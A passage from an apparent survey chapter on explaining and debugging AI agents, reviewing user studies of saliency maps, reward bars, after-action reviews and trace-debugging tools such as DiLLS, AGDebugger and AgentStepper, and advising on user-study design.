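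### Policy summaries

Saliency maps and reward bars each explain one decision, and an agent may make thousands. A policy summary shows a person a small selection of them. One way to choose is to measure how much is at stake in each state:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

Suppose a self-driving agent can keep its lane, change lanes or brake. On an empty road it might value these actions at 50, 49 and 47, which gives I(s) = 3. In heavy traffic the values might be 40, 35 and −60, which gives I(s) = 100. A summary would include the heavy traffic and leave out the empty road. Anderson and colleagues describe a study by Huang and colleagues that selected critical moments from simulated driving in a similar way. Seeing these moments led people to place more trust in the agent that had trained for longer.

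The formula relies on the agent's own estimates, which is a serious weakness for diagnosis. If an agent wrongly estimates that every action is safe at a busy junction, I(s) will be small and the summary will omit the junction. Such a summary is better at showing which situations the agent has learned to treat as important than at revealing gaps in its learning.

### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual explanation describes a state s′, very similar to s, in which the agent would choose a different action. For the agent that attacked the strong fort, the explanation might be that it would have attacked the weak fort if the strong fort's health had been 40 instead of 90. A program finds s′ by searching for the smallest change that gives another action the highest Q. A saliency map could show that the fort's health mattered, but the counterfactual also shows in which direction and by how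 much it would have had to change to alter the decision.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) argues that this form suits how people reason, because they tend to ask why one thing happened instead of another. It also notes that researchers have so far applied the method only to simple environments such as grid worlds and Atari games. The search becomes harder as states become more complicated. Many small changes could each alter the decision, and some would produce states that could never occur.

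### Maps and bars, alone and together

Anderson and colleagues tested saliency maps and reward bars on 124 people at Oregon State University, none of whom had taken an AI course or were majoring in computer science. One group saw the saliency maps, one saw the bars, one saw both and one saw neither. For each of the same 14 decisions in the strategy game, participants predicted which quarter of the game map the agent would attack, then saw what it did and, except in the group shown neither, an explanation. At the end they described how the agent worked, and the researchers graded the descriptions against a list of its main principles, such as maximising its score.

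People who saw both the reward bars and the maps gave significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither. When the researchers pooled the groups, those who had seen the bars did better than those who hadn't (p = 0.012). The evidence for the maps was weaker (p = 0.086). The two explanations also drew attention to different things. Of the fifteen people who noticed that the agent behaved differently when it was close to death, ten had seen the maps. Only eight people noticed its exaggerated fear of harming friends. All eight had seen the bars, but about fifty others who had seen them didn't mention it, so most people can miss a fault even when an explanation displays it.

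However, no group's predictions improved over the session, and at three of the 14 decisions the people with both explanations were the least accurate and those with neither were the most. At one of these, the agent attacked the enemy fort with the lowest health, which people without explanations could guess easily. Participants with both explanations tried to consider everything they had seen, and one found it "confusing all around to figure out the main factor for movement". This group ran out of time on 17 decisions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined.

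Explanations didn't help much with the agent's stranger choices either. At one decision, 77% of participants predicted wrongly, many because they expected the agent to attack a tank threatening a friendly city. The agent attacked tanks only when there was no other enemy to attack.

In the longer 2020 account of the experiment, Anderson and colleagues add the participants' NASA-TLX workload ratings. People who saw reward bars reported about half a standard deviation more mental demand than people who saw only saliency maps. People who saw both also felt more time pressure than the separate effects of maps and bars would predict. But they could consult four times as many maps as the group that saw maps alone, so the amount of material may account for some of the extra load. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the people without explanations predicted correctly, and the researchers suggest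 offering explanations on demand so that people can skip the ones they don't need.

*Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018) reports an earlier experiment with a Pac-Man agent, in which saliency maps were only as helpful as plain screenshots to people predicting what the agent would do.

### Whether people can identify an agent's goal

Someone may be able to predict an agent's next move without knowing what it is trying to achieve. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could identify an agent's goal from explanations of its decisions. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. One hundred people recruited online saw the explanations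 and chose which of the four goals each agent was pursuing. Each person answered four questions for each of four types of explanation. Random guessing would have been correct 25% of the time.

| Explanation | What people saw | Correct goals | Self-rated understanding (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar past behaviour | A video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
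| Predicted rewards | The rewards the agent expected at each of the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Next action | A sentence describing the agent's next move | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | The parts of the screen that most affected the next move | 22.5% | 3.23 |

With saliency maps, people did no better than chance, and for every goal the most common answer was wrong. They most often thought that the agent trying to lose a life was trying to eat dots. Atrey and colleagues' criticism would lead us to expect this. People who see only which objects matter have to make up a reason, and a reason that makes sense for a human player doesn't fit an agent that is trying to lose.

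The second method in the table is related to reward decomposition but splits the expected reward by time instead of by type. Its result is weaker than it looks, because losing a life was the only goal with negative rewards and people could recognise it from the minus signs. They identified that goal correctly 50.5% of the time but were close to guessing on the other three.

Participants were also poor judges of their own answers. They were confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those 188 were right. Participants gave the sentence about the next move almost the same rating for understanding as the video, although people who saw the video were nearly twice as accurate. Towers and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which people also performed poorly despite high confidence. Septon and colleagues had people use policy summaries and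 reward decomposition to choose the better of two agents. Huber and colleagues had people use counterfactual images to work out which rewards an agent valued most.

The study doesn't show that the winning method is better than watching the agent play, because no participants did only that. Some participants also said that the explanations or the task confused them, so clearer instructions might have raised the scores. The study still revises the earlier findings. In Anderson and colleagues' experiment, maps seemed to add something when people studied 14 decisions over two hours, but people apparently learn almost nothing about the agent's purpose from a map of a single decision.

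These results are a reason to be careful with studies that rely on participants' opinions. In *CausalXRL* (2026), experts found causal diagrams of an agent's behaviour useful, but too few experts took part for a statistical comparison. Participants in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) rated a new kind of explanation for teams of agents higher than a baseline, even though it was more complex. That study also counted correct predictions, which are better evidence than ratings. Many papers have no participants. Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study.

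### After-Action Review for AI

The Oregon State group had meanwhile moved on from comparing explanations to giving people a procedure for using them, a change of direction described in Dodge, Anderson and colleagues' *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*. They adapted the after-action review, which the US Army devised in the 1970s to help soldiers learn from training exercises. In Dodge, Khanna and colleagues (2021), *After-Action Review for AI (AAR/AI)*, the procedure has seven steps:

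1. A facilitator explains the rules of the game and of the review.
2. The facilitator explains the agent's objective.
3. The reviewer states what should happen next.
4. The reviewer watches the agent and describes what happened.
5. The reviewer explains why it happened, with the help of an explanation.
6. The reviewer suggests what the agent should have done differently.
7. After repeating steps 3 to 6 for several decisions, the reviewer draws general lessons about the agent.

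The third step matters because people commit to an expectation before they see the result. Someone who read only the agent's account of a bad move might easily find it reasonable.

Dodge and colleagues first tried the procedure with 11 students, who reviewed an agent playing a custom game in StarCraft II. In the game, two players buy troops each round to attack each other's bases in two lanes. The agent chose its moves by building a search tree. It listed promising actions, predicted the opponent's replies and the resulting situation, and repeated this for a second round. The students saw part of this tree on paper. Many said the questions kept their thinking organised, although some found them repetitive. Several became certain that the agent had a long-term plan, such as destroying the enemy's bottom base. The tree could not have shown such a plan, because the agent looked only two rounds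 ahead.

In a second study, 22 students reviewed the agent on a computer. One group saw the tree with its predicted situations, and the other saw only the possible actions and their estimated values. The group with the full tree made 48 comments that drew on the explanation, and the other group made 20. The groups also reported different kinds of faults. People who saw only the actions and values disagreed with the agent's strategy, for instance by asking why it hadn't spent all its money. Some of those with the full tree compared its predictions with what happened next and found that a prediction about enemy troops was wrong. Unlike a disagreement over strategy, which may just be a matter of opinion, a false prediction is a definite fault that a developer can look for in the code or the training.

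The fuller explanation didn't seem to demand more mental effort. The median rating for mental demand was 11 with the full tree and 14.5 without it, but frustration was higher with the tree (9 against 3). Only 15 people filled in the questionnaire, so these differences could be due to chance. Ten of the 21 people whose screens the researchers could analyse only panned and zoomed, so the only explanation they got was what the tool displayed at first.

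*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the procedure itself made a difference, which neither of the studies above did. Its 65 participants knew strategy games but had no training in AI. A coin toss decided who would use the procedure. Both groups watched the same agent lose and examined the same search trees, which contained ten known bugs. The bugs had arisen naturally in training, though the researchers exaggerated some that were too subtle to notice. In one, the agent predicted that the enemy would have two of a certain kind of soldier in the next round, when the enemy's only building for them could produce just one. In another, the agent predicted a chance of winning of over 99% for one move and 0.1% for a nearly identical one.

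| Average per person | With the procedure | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Share of the ten bugs found (recall) | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Share of reports that were real bugs (precision) | 17.9% | 11.6% |

People who used the procedure found about three times as many bugs, and a larger share of their reports was correct, so the gain didn't come only from reporting more problems. The paper's claim that they were almost six times as likely to find any particular bug is based on an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. Even with the procedure, people missed more than three quarters of the ten bugs, and over 80% of the problems they reported weren't among those ten.

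Khanna and colleagues expected the extra questions to increase cognitive load, but none of the five NASA-TLX scales they used showed a significant difference. Fourteen people didn't complete the questionnaire, so the comparison could easily have missed a small effect. People who followed the procedure did spend significantly more time on the task. They had to answer questions about what had happened, why, and what they would change, and to finish each row of the tree before starting another. They could also label the problems they found, and those who used labels for concepts from the game or from AI tended to find more bugs. It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from the questions, the orderly search, the labels or the extra time. In any case, a good explanation is much more useful to an operator who has a systematic way of checking it.

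The group later worked on adapting the procedure to agents in more complex environments. Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues' *Why did my AI agent lose?* uses visual analysis tools to support the review, because nobody could check every decision by hand.

### Explaining a robot's failure to a non-expert

A person who has to help a household robot when it stops is unlikely to know about search trees. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) studies what such a person needs to be told. In the study, a simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. The robot could fail for six reasons, some of them visible, such as the object being too far away, and others internal faults that could not be seen in the scene.

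The researchers recruited 80 people online and excluded 10 who identified every cause correctly without help, because they were probably not novices. The remaining 70 first diagnosed six failures without explanations, then twelve more under one of five conditions. One group still received no explanation. The shortest explanation gave only the failed action: "Robot could not find the object." A second added the context (the object was hidden from view), a third instead added the history (the robot had finished scanning the area before it failed), and a fourth added both. For each failure, participants chose a cause and a solution, and the researchers measured how much each person improved between the two stages.

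People identified the cause significantly better when explanations included context than when they got no explanation or only the failed action. Explanations with history also helped more than no explanation. Explanations with both context and history worked best overall, and they helped with internal faults as well as visible ones. Explanations affected how well people chose a solution in the same direction, but more weakly.

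The advantage of context is unsurprising, because "the object is hidden from view" nearly states the answer. The more useful finding is that naming the failed action wasn't enough. Das and colleagues make a similar point about HIGHLIGHTS, a policy-summary method that uses short animations to show non-experts what an agent can do. Someone who must help a robot also needs to know why it can't do something.

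The hand-written explanations were always correct, but a robot's own may not be. Das and colleagues therefore trained a small neural network to write explanations with context and history from the robot's internal data, and tested it in a simulated office that wasn't used in training. Its explanations were right in 82% of cases, averaged across ten versions of the network. In a second study, 41 people diagnosed failures in the office. Those who read the network's explanations identified causes much better than those who had none, and about as well as those who read hand-written ones.

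That result is probably somewhat optimistic. The researchers chose the best of the ten networks by its performance in the same office simulations that they then used in the user study. The study also found no difference between generated and hand-written explanations, but with only 12 to 15 people per group, this is weak evidence that they are equally good. And the study doesn't separate out the cases in which the network gave the wrong cause, which might lead a householder to move the milk carton closer when the problem was another object in front of it.

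*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) addresses robots that have learned the wrong reward, and so may carry out a task smoothly but still do it badly. The robot identifies a feature of the task that its training left unclear, such as how close it may come to an object, and explains this when it asks a person for another demonstration. The person can then demonstrate the behaviour the robot hasn't learned, without having to infer the problem by watching it fail.

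## Tools for reading, pausing and rerunning a trace

Researchers have built tools that reduce the work of reading a trace and testing a repair. Some condense the trace. Others let the operator pause a run or return to an earlier point in it, then change something and see what happens.

### Arranging a trace in layers

DiLLS, the tool that Sheng and colleagues built, takes its structure from activity theory, a framework that psychologists use to describe what people do. The theory distinguishes an activity, the actions that serve it and the operations that carry out each action. If organising a volunteer event is the activity, coordinating the volunteers is an action and sending an email is an operation. DiLLS sorts a trace in the same way:

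- **Activity:** A table lists each plan the agents tried and the actions in it. It shows whether each action was completed, failed or never started, which agents worked on it, and when they made progress. A warning icon between two plans opens the agents' own account of why the earlier plan failed.
- **Action:** A list shows the operations within one action, such as opening a web page or reading it, with a short summary of each result.
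- **Operation:** The original log entry appears in full.

In the run about the 1977 Yankees, an operator could start with the action that failed, see the Orchestrator's instruction next to the Web Surfer's result, and only then open the log entry for the batting table. The operator wouldn't have to rebuild the agents' plan from notes, as some developers in the formative interviews did.

Ordinary logs contain little of this information. DiLLS obtains it by prompting the agents to assess their own progress, and a language model then summarises the operations. This method works best for teams with a central planner, like Magentic-One. In a team without one, the tool would have to infer the plan from individual steps, which Sheng and colleagues expect to be harder.

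DiLLS doesn't name the cause of a failure. Sheng and colleagues left that judgement to people because they worried that a fully automatic diagnosis could be wrong and mislead the reader.

### Flowcharts, verdicts and suggested fixes

Other tools also evaluate the run for the operator. Wang and colleagues designed XAgen partly for people who work with agents but know little about AI. It reads the configuration files of a workflow built with CrewAI, a framework for assembling teams of agents, and draws each agent, task and tool as a block in a flowchart. During the run, XAgen extracts events from the raw log and activates the blocks in turn. The operator can replay the run later.

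When a task ends, a language model compares its output with the task's description, the expected output and any comments that people left on earlier attempts. It outputs "yes", "no" or "unsure" with a reason. XAgen converts these answers to 1, 0 and 0.5 and displays a moving average over past runs as a ring on the block. The operator can then edit the agents' instructions in the same window and run the workflow again. The ring can be slow to reflect a successful repair. After three failures and one success, an average over the four runs would be 25%, so the operator has to open the latest answer to see that the repair worked.

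*XAI for Coding Agent Failures* (Joshi, 2026) describes a system that also recommends repairs. GPT-4.1 assigns each failed run to one of five categories, such as misunderstanding the problem or running out of attempts. The system then produces a report with a diagram of the run, a written explanation of the cause, the smallest change that would have led to success, and a list of fixes. A typical fix is to raise the limit on attempts.

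The categories come from 32 failures of a single coding agent. In 18 of them, the agent ran out of attempts, which is unsurprising because Joshi limited some runs to one or two. Another agent with a higher limit would probably have a different mix of failures.

### When the condensed version is wrong

Sheng and colleagues acknowledge that language models can make mistakes in summaries. In their user study, one participant noticed that the agents had changed their plan, found the web address of an article again, and again failed to get the information they needed from it. DiLLS wrongly displayed this as progress because the agents had judged it so. This looked odd to the participant, who checked the details and concluded that the agents weren't taking account of what their earlier plans had achieved.

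A marker that wrongly shows an action as completed is more dangerous, because it gives the operator a reason to skip that action. In the website run, the agent acted as if it had moved to the repository's folder. If DiLLS had asked it about its progress then, the agent would presumably have reported success, and the table would have hidden the decisive error. Markers based on an agent's self-assessment are therefore least reliable for silent defects, which are also the hardest to find by reading.

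A separate model produces XAgen's verdicts, but it receives only the output of each task, not the steps or sources behind it. In the earlier boiler example, a well-written email containing last year's price could fit the description of the writing task, so the model might approve it unless somebody had specified the correct price or year. If the model did reject the email, the flowchart would mark the writer's task as a failure, even though the error came from the searcher opening the wrong list. Wang and colleagues haven't yet tested how often the verdicts are right.

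Joshi tested the failure labels. GPT-4.1 chose the right category for 26 of the 32 failures. It was right in 19 of the 21 cases where it reported high confidence and in 7 of the other 11. An operator could therefore accept the confident labels provisionally and examine the others. But the categories came from these same failures, so accuracy on new runs may be lower. The system also tended to choose one dominant category when a run had several faults.

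### What people found with condensed traces

Sheng and colleagues tested DiLLS with 12 people who had built multi-agent systems. Each person spent 20 minutes on one failed Magentic-One run with DiLLS and 20 minutes on another with a baseline tool that showed the log in chronological order. The researchers used four runs in total and balanced which run went with which tool.

| Measure | DiLLS | Chronological log |
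|---|---|---|
| Failures reported per person | 3.67 | 2.25 |
| Confidence in the diagnosis (1 to 5) | 4.50 | 3.42 |
| Failures reported by all three people who examined the run | 58% | 20% |
| Failures reported by only one of the three | 17% | 50% |

The differences in failures reported and in confidence were statistically significant, and participants also rated their workload lower on the NASA-TLX when using DiLLS. DiLLS was especially useful for noticing impractical plans and skipped actions. One participant had never realised that agents could skip a planned action.

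Without an answer key, however, the first row counts only the failures that participants thought they had found. They reported 44 with DiLLS and 27 with the log, but nobody knows how many were real. Sheng and colleagues asked participants to support each failure with evidence, which should have discouraged guesses. Still, a participant could report four real errors and miss the decisive one.

The higher agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems. Everyone who examined a run with DiLLS saw the same summaries and status markers, so a mistake in a summary or marker could have led all three people to the same wrong conclusion. People reading the log had to choose where to look, so they would have differed more even if they were equally accurate.

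The evidence for XAgen consists of ratings from eight people whom Wang and colleagues recruited from their own organisation. The researchers deliberately misconfigured two workflows, one meant to improve a web page and the other to write a literature review with a summary table. Each person had 20 minutes to improve one workflow with XAgen and 20 minutes to improve the other with raw logs and AgentOps, a commercial monitoring dashboard.

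Participants rated XAgen higher for understanding, usability, helpfulness and satisfaction. They liked the flowchart best and found the commenting feature least useful, partly because they had too little time to run the workflow repeatedly. The researchers didn't measure how quickly participants found faults or whether the participants' changes were correct. Their conclusion that XAgen helped people locate failures more efficiently therefore goes beyond the evidence.

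Some participants copied parts of the model's verdicts into the agents' instructions. One found the verdicts "sometimes even more thorough than my own". Copying saves the operator from writing a correction, but it can also add a wrong verdict to the instructions without anyone checking it.

Joshi reports much larger benefits. Ten software developers and ten people in roles such as design and product management diagnosed failures in three conditions: with the raw trace, with the trace and an explanation from a chatbot of their choice, and with the system's report. On average, the developers identified the cause correctly 42% of the time with the trace, 68% with the chatbot and 89% with the report. Their average times were 8.4, 5.2 and 3.0 minutes. The other participants' accuracy was 18% with the trace and 76% with the report.

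These results deserve little weight. Each person diagnosed only one failure in each condition, and Joshi doesn't report rotating the failures between conditions, so the failures diagnosed with the report may have been easier. The accuracy scores are also hard to interpret. If the ten developers had each been marked right or wrong on one failure, their average would have been a multiple of 10%. The scores must therefore include partial credit, but Joshi doesn't explain how it was awarded.

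The paper also gives inconsistent figures for planning failures: a table counts them as 1 of the 32 failures, or about 3%, while the text puts them at 43.8%. Participants who received the report could copy its recommendations when proposing a repair, so their higher scores for repair quality may reflect how good the recommendations were rather than how well participants understood the failure.

### Returning to an earlier message

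Epperson and colleagues' AGDebugger lets an operator test a suspected step without restarting the run. It saves a checkpoint of every agent's state before the agent team processes each message. For the Web Surfer agent, this state includes the current page's address and scroll position.

The operator can test a different instruction by editing an earlier message in the log. AGDebugger restores the agents to the checkpoint for that message, sends them the edited version and lets them continue. The operator can also rerun from a message without editing it to see what happens on a second try. The new messages form a separate session, and the original remains available. An overview shows each session as a column of coloured blocks, with a line marking where it branched off.

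Restarting from an edited message saves the most time when the suspected error comes late in a run. An operator who wants to change message 60 doesn't have to wait for the agents to produce the first 59 again. It also makes the comparison fairer, because both versions have the same history up to the edited message. After a full restart, the agents might not reach the same situation. Laminar, a commercial debugging tool, also restarts agents from a chosen point, and its documentation lists this difficulty in reaching the same situation again as one of the main problems in debugging long runs. DBOS, which makes software for running workflows, also lets developers restart from a completed step using the saved results of earlier ones.

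AGDebugger's checkpoints don't save the programs running inside a web page or the data on the website's servers. If an agent had put something in an online shopping basket, going back to an earlier message might leave it there. Epperson and colleagues consider an approximate checkpoint good enough because the agents look at their surroundings again before continuing. That is reasonable when an agent is reading a public page, but less so when it is changing an account or a database.

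Some actions can't be undone. In the boiler example, the operator could return to step 2 and have the searcher open this year's price list. But the customer would already have received the wrong price, and the rerun would send a second email. To prevent the second email, the operator would have to replace the mail program with a simulated one or stop the rerun before the email step.

### Pausing a run and inspecting the code

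AgentStepper, the tool that Hutter and Pradel built for coding agents, adapts the breakpoint, which programmers use to pause a program at a chosen place and examine it. By default, it can pause a run before and after each request to the language model and each use of a tool. The operator can then move forward one event at a time or let the run continue.

During a pause, the operator can edit the prompt, the model's reply, the tool call or the tool's output. Editing the prompt shows how the model responds to other instructions. By editing the model's reply, the operator can test whether the program that connects the model to its tools handles that reply correctly, without waiting for the model to produce it by chance.

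Pausing at every event would be impractical in a run that lasts hours, so breakpoints help most when the operator already has some idea where the problem is. The agent's developer also has to connect AgentStepper to the agent. Hutter and Pradel did this for three coding agents by changing 39 to 42 lines of code in each.

AgentStepper also condenses the trace. It displays a run as two conversations side by side, one between the connecting program and the model and the other between the program and the tools. A language model summarises each event in one sentence. It also sees the previous event and is told to describe only what has changed, so that the summary leaves out the instructions that agents repeat in every prompt. The operator can open the full text of any message and compare it with another.

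AgentStepper saves a version of the code after every tool call and shows the lines the agent added or removed. Operators normally cannot see these intermediate changes, and an agent that fails may leave no code for them to examine.

The saved versions provide evidence that may be missing from the agent's messages. In one task from the user study, an agent called RepairAgent tried to fix some code. The tool returned a success message, but a bug had prevented the change. An accurate summary of that message would have repeated the false report, while the code history showed that nothing had changed. In the website run, a similar history would have shown new files appearing in the wrong folder long before the first error message.

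### What people achieved with interactive tools

Epperson and colleagues first tested whether AGDebugger helped people identify errors. Six people each examined one failed run with the full tool and another with a version that had no overview and didn't let them return to earlier messages. They described the errors equally well with both versions. Five of the six preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages. With so few people, the study could have missed a modest difference in quality, but it gives no reason to think these features improve diagnosis.

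Eight other people then spent 30 minutes trying to repair a failed run with the full tool. They received a list of the errors the first group found, so they had much less diagnosis to do. Of their 24 edits, 14 gave the agents more specific instructions, 5 simplified an instruction, and 5 changed the plan.

The two participants who got the agents to produce the correct answer both edited messages near the beginning of the run. Epperson and colleagues think that late edits may have less effect because the agents still read all the earlier messages, which can outweigh the new one. One participant was so frustrated that they wrote "DO NOT GIVE ME A SUMMARY OF THE WHOLE PAGE" in an instruction. Other edits failed because participants didn't know how the agents worked. For example, some asked the Web Surfer to visit three websites before replying, but it can perform only one operation per instruction.

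Participants nevertheless rated the ability to return to earlier messages 4.9 out of 5 on average. They said that trying out changes helped them understand the agents, and that understanding may be valuable even when the repair fails. Since nobody in this part of the study used a different tool, it isn't clear whether they would have learned less by restarting the agents or reading the log for another half hour.

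Hutter and Pradel compared AgentStepper with raw logs in a study of 12 computer science students and doctoral candidates. Six used AgentStepper, and six read the logs in a code editor. Everyone had 25 minutes to answer 14 questions about a run in which an agent kept repeating the same edit. They then examined two failed runs and had 12 minutes with each to find a bug in the agent's connecting program.

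| Measure | AgentStepper | Raw logs |
|---|---|---|
| Score on questions about a run | 67% | 64% |
| Bugs identified | 6 of 10 attempts | 2 of 12 attempts |
| Frustration (1 to 7, lower is better) | 2.4 | 5.4 |

The AgentStepper group has only ten attempts at finding bugs because Hutter and Pradel excluded one person who had worked with both agents before. They report that the difference in bugs found was statistically significant, though that is a strong claim for groups this small. They call the scores in the first row means in the abstract and medians in the results section. Either way, people understood the run about equally well with both tools.

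The code history may explain why AgentStepper helped people more with finding bugs than with understanding a run. It showed directly that RepairAgent's correction had not reached the code, which was much harder to see in the logs. But the code history can't be the whole explanation, because people with AgentStepper just as often found the other bug, which prevented an agent from connecting to a container (an isolated environment for running software). The one-sentence summaries may have helped them reach the relevant event in time.

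Average workload was lower with AgentStepper on every scale and task, but only 3 of the 15 differences were statistically significant. One of the three was that the AgentStepper group felt considerably more successful at answering questions about the run, although its score was only three percentage points higher.

Participants examined finished runs that the researchers had loaded into AgentStepper. The study therefore tested how well the tool displays a trace and provides no evidence about breakpoints or live editing.

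### Telling a repair from a lucky rerun

Participants in the AGDebugger study were often unsure whether their edits had made a difference. A checkpoint keeps the earlier part of the run constant, but the continuation still varies.

Epperson and colleagues suggest running the same edit several times. The operator also needs several reruns without the edit, as in the test of the refund agent's memory. Suppose the agents succeed in four of five reruns with the edit and one of five without it. If the edit had no effect and five of the ten reruns were going to succeed anyway, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 21% of the time. If all five reruns with the edit succeeded and only one without it did, the probability would fall to about 5%.

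Even ten reruns can confirm only a large effect. If each takes ten minutes and they run one after another, the operator waits 100 minutes to test one edit. AGDebugger makes each rerun quicker but doesn't reduce the number needed.

### Diagnosing and rerunning without a person

A program can also do the reading, editing and rerunning. *AgentDebugX* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit that works in four stages, which Vaughan (2026), in *AgentDebugX and the Closed-Loop Debugging Gap*, describes in more detail:

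1. **Detect:** Simple rules look for obvious problems, such as badly formed tool calls, loops and premature claims of success. If the rules can't classify the failure, a language model compares part of the trace with a list of 19 failure types.
2. **Attribute:** A model reads the whole trace and names a suspect step. It then makes a separate search, either by following the work backwards from agent to agent or, if there is only one agent, by repeatedly narrowing the range of steps. If the two searches produce different suspects, the model compares them and chooses one.
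3. **Recover:** The toolkit turns the diagnosis into an instruction for the next attempt.
4. **Rerun:** The agent tries the task again with that instruction.

AgentDebugX gives the operator the suspected step, an explanation, quotations from the trace and one proposed fix. According to its download page, it can also arrange the diagnosis like a Python error message, with the root cause first and the visible failure last.

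Zhu and colleagues tested the toolkit on 73 GAIA tasks that an agent had failed. It repaired 13 of them with one rerun each, which raised the agent's overall success rate from 55.8% to 63.6%. Three other self-correction methods repaired four to six tasks each. Those methods also got a second attempt, so luck alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

A successful rerun doesn't prove that the diagnosis was right, however, because general advice to check a source or try another approach could rescue a run even if the diagnosis was wrong about the step. On the Who&When benchmark, the toolkit identified the correct agent and step in 28.8% of runs with a small open model, compared with 21.7% for the best method that read the trace only once. *CUADebug* (2026), which tests automatic diagnosis for agents that operate computers, similarly warns that its reruns don't isolate the quality of the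 diagnosis, because they differed in where the agent restarted and how the prompt presented the diagnosis.

In *Autonomous Repair for Multi-Agent Systems via Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2026), a language model checks the diagnosis against the trace before the system intervenes. If the model confirms that there was a failure, the system returns the agents to the checkpoint where the failure began and gives them guidance. Otherwise, it lets them continue with any guidance left over from an earlier repair. This could prevent some needless reruns, but a trace that misled the first diagnosis may also lead the model to confirm it.

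### What remains for the operator

Somebody still has to notice that a run has failed. Zhu and colleagues knew which 73 tasks needed repair because GAIA has an answer key. Without one, the toolkit has to rely on its rules and its language model, and there may be little for the rules to detect. In a trace printed in *Repair or Resample?* (2026), an agent made three successful requests to Wikipedia about the writer Stephen King and finished on his page, but the expected answer was a duration of 1 hour and 33 minutes. None of the tool results contained an error message, so only someone who understood the task could tell that the agent had gone wrong.

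The operator also has to judge the result of the rerun. If AgentDebugX reran the Yankees task and got 519, an operator without the answer key would have two plausible numbers and would need to check the batting table to choose between them. That is much less work than reading 71 messages, but the operator might skip it if the tool presented the second answer as a repair.

After the automatic reruns, 60 of the 73 tasks remained unsolved. An operator who took these over would start with a diagnosis, but one that had already failed to produce a repair. The remaining tasks are probably also harder on average, because the toolkit has solved some of the easy ones. Operators would have 18% fewer failures to handle, but the time they spend on them might fall by less.

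A successful rerun fixes one run but doesn't change the agent. If the Orchestrator keeps giving vague instructions, a developer has to decide whether to rewrite its prompt and, if so, check that the new prompt doesn't cause failures in other tasks. AgentDebugX can save past failures and their repairs to use in later diagnoses. It can also propose new failure types when existing ones don't fit, but Vaughan notes that a person has to approve each one before it is added to the list.

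## How to design a user study of explanations

Many studies of debugging tools can't show whether people found the real fault, usually because of a decision researchers made when designing the study. Some used failures without a known cause, and others recorded only ratings. Each design decision limits the later ones, so researchers have to begin with the claim they want to test.

### The claim

A testable claim names the people, the task, the comparison and the outcome. For example, one could claim that developers who read a tool's diagnosis identify the decisive error in more failed runs than developers who read a chatbot's explanation. "This tool helps developers" is too vague to test because it leaves out the task, the comparison and the specific outcome.

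The claim also determines what may differ between the conditions. *Code-Grounded Agentic Explanations for Static Analysis Vulnerability Findings* (Johnson, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE, a tool that explains security warnings from an automatic code checker. Many such warnings are false alarms, so developers have to work out which are real and how to fix them. Twenty-four people used both an old version of SAFE and a new one, which had a different layout and an agent that read the project's code before explaining a warning. The study could show whether the redesign as a whole helped, but not which change was responsible. That is enough for a company deciding whether to switch versions, but someone building the next tool would learn more from removing one feature at a time, as Wang and colleagues plan to do with XAgen.

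A claim about an explanation's effect should also allow for the possibility that the explanation does harm. Johnson and colleagues tested for differences in both directions because a shorter explanation might remove clutter or hide something the developer needs.

### Real tasks and stand-ins

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) distinguishes three levels of evaluation. In application-grounded evaluation, the intended users of an explanation do the real task it is meant to support, as when developers use it to repair an agent. In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simpler task, such as choosing the better of two explanations, predicting what a system will do, or saying what would have to change for it to act differently. Functionally grounded evaluation has no participants and uses a formal proxy for the quality of an explanation.

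Step accuracy is a functionally grounded measure, while identifying the goals of Ms. Pac-Man agents is a human-grounded task. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider functionally grounded measures most appropriate once studies with people have validated them. Validating step accuracy would mean showing that people diagnose more failures correctly when they use a method that scores higher on it.

A study that uses a simplified task can reach a different conclusion from one that uses the real task. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) showed people photographs of meals along with a simulated AI that judged whether the fat content exceeded a certain percentage. The AI was right about 75% of the meals. It explained its answers with either four photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people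 did the simplified task of predicting the AI's answer. In another, people judged the meals themselves and could use the AI's answer as advice, and 65 of them saw explanations.

Among people who predicted the AI's answer, 62% preferred the photographs, while 63% of those who judged the meals preferred the ingredient lists. Yet when the AI's advice was wrong, people judged 48% of the meals correctly with the lists and 63% with the photographs. The simplified task of predicting the AI's answer showed no difference in accuracy between the two explanations. So you could not have told from accuracy on that task, or from people's ratings in the real one, which explanation protected better against the AI's errors.

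Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the prediction task made people pay attention to the explanations, whereas people judging meals could ignore them. A debugging study that asked participants which step an explanation blamed could likewise make them pay attention to the explanation, but they could answer correctly without considering whether that step caused the failure.

Asking people to think aloud may also change their behaviour. When 11 people judged the meals while describing their thoughts, 8 preferred the photographs, as people in the prediction task had. But this was a small group, mostly graduate students in a laboratory, and the earlier participants had worked online, so thinking aloud may not explain the reversal. Still, researchers who want realistic times and workload ratings should ask most of their questions after the task.

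### Participants

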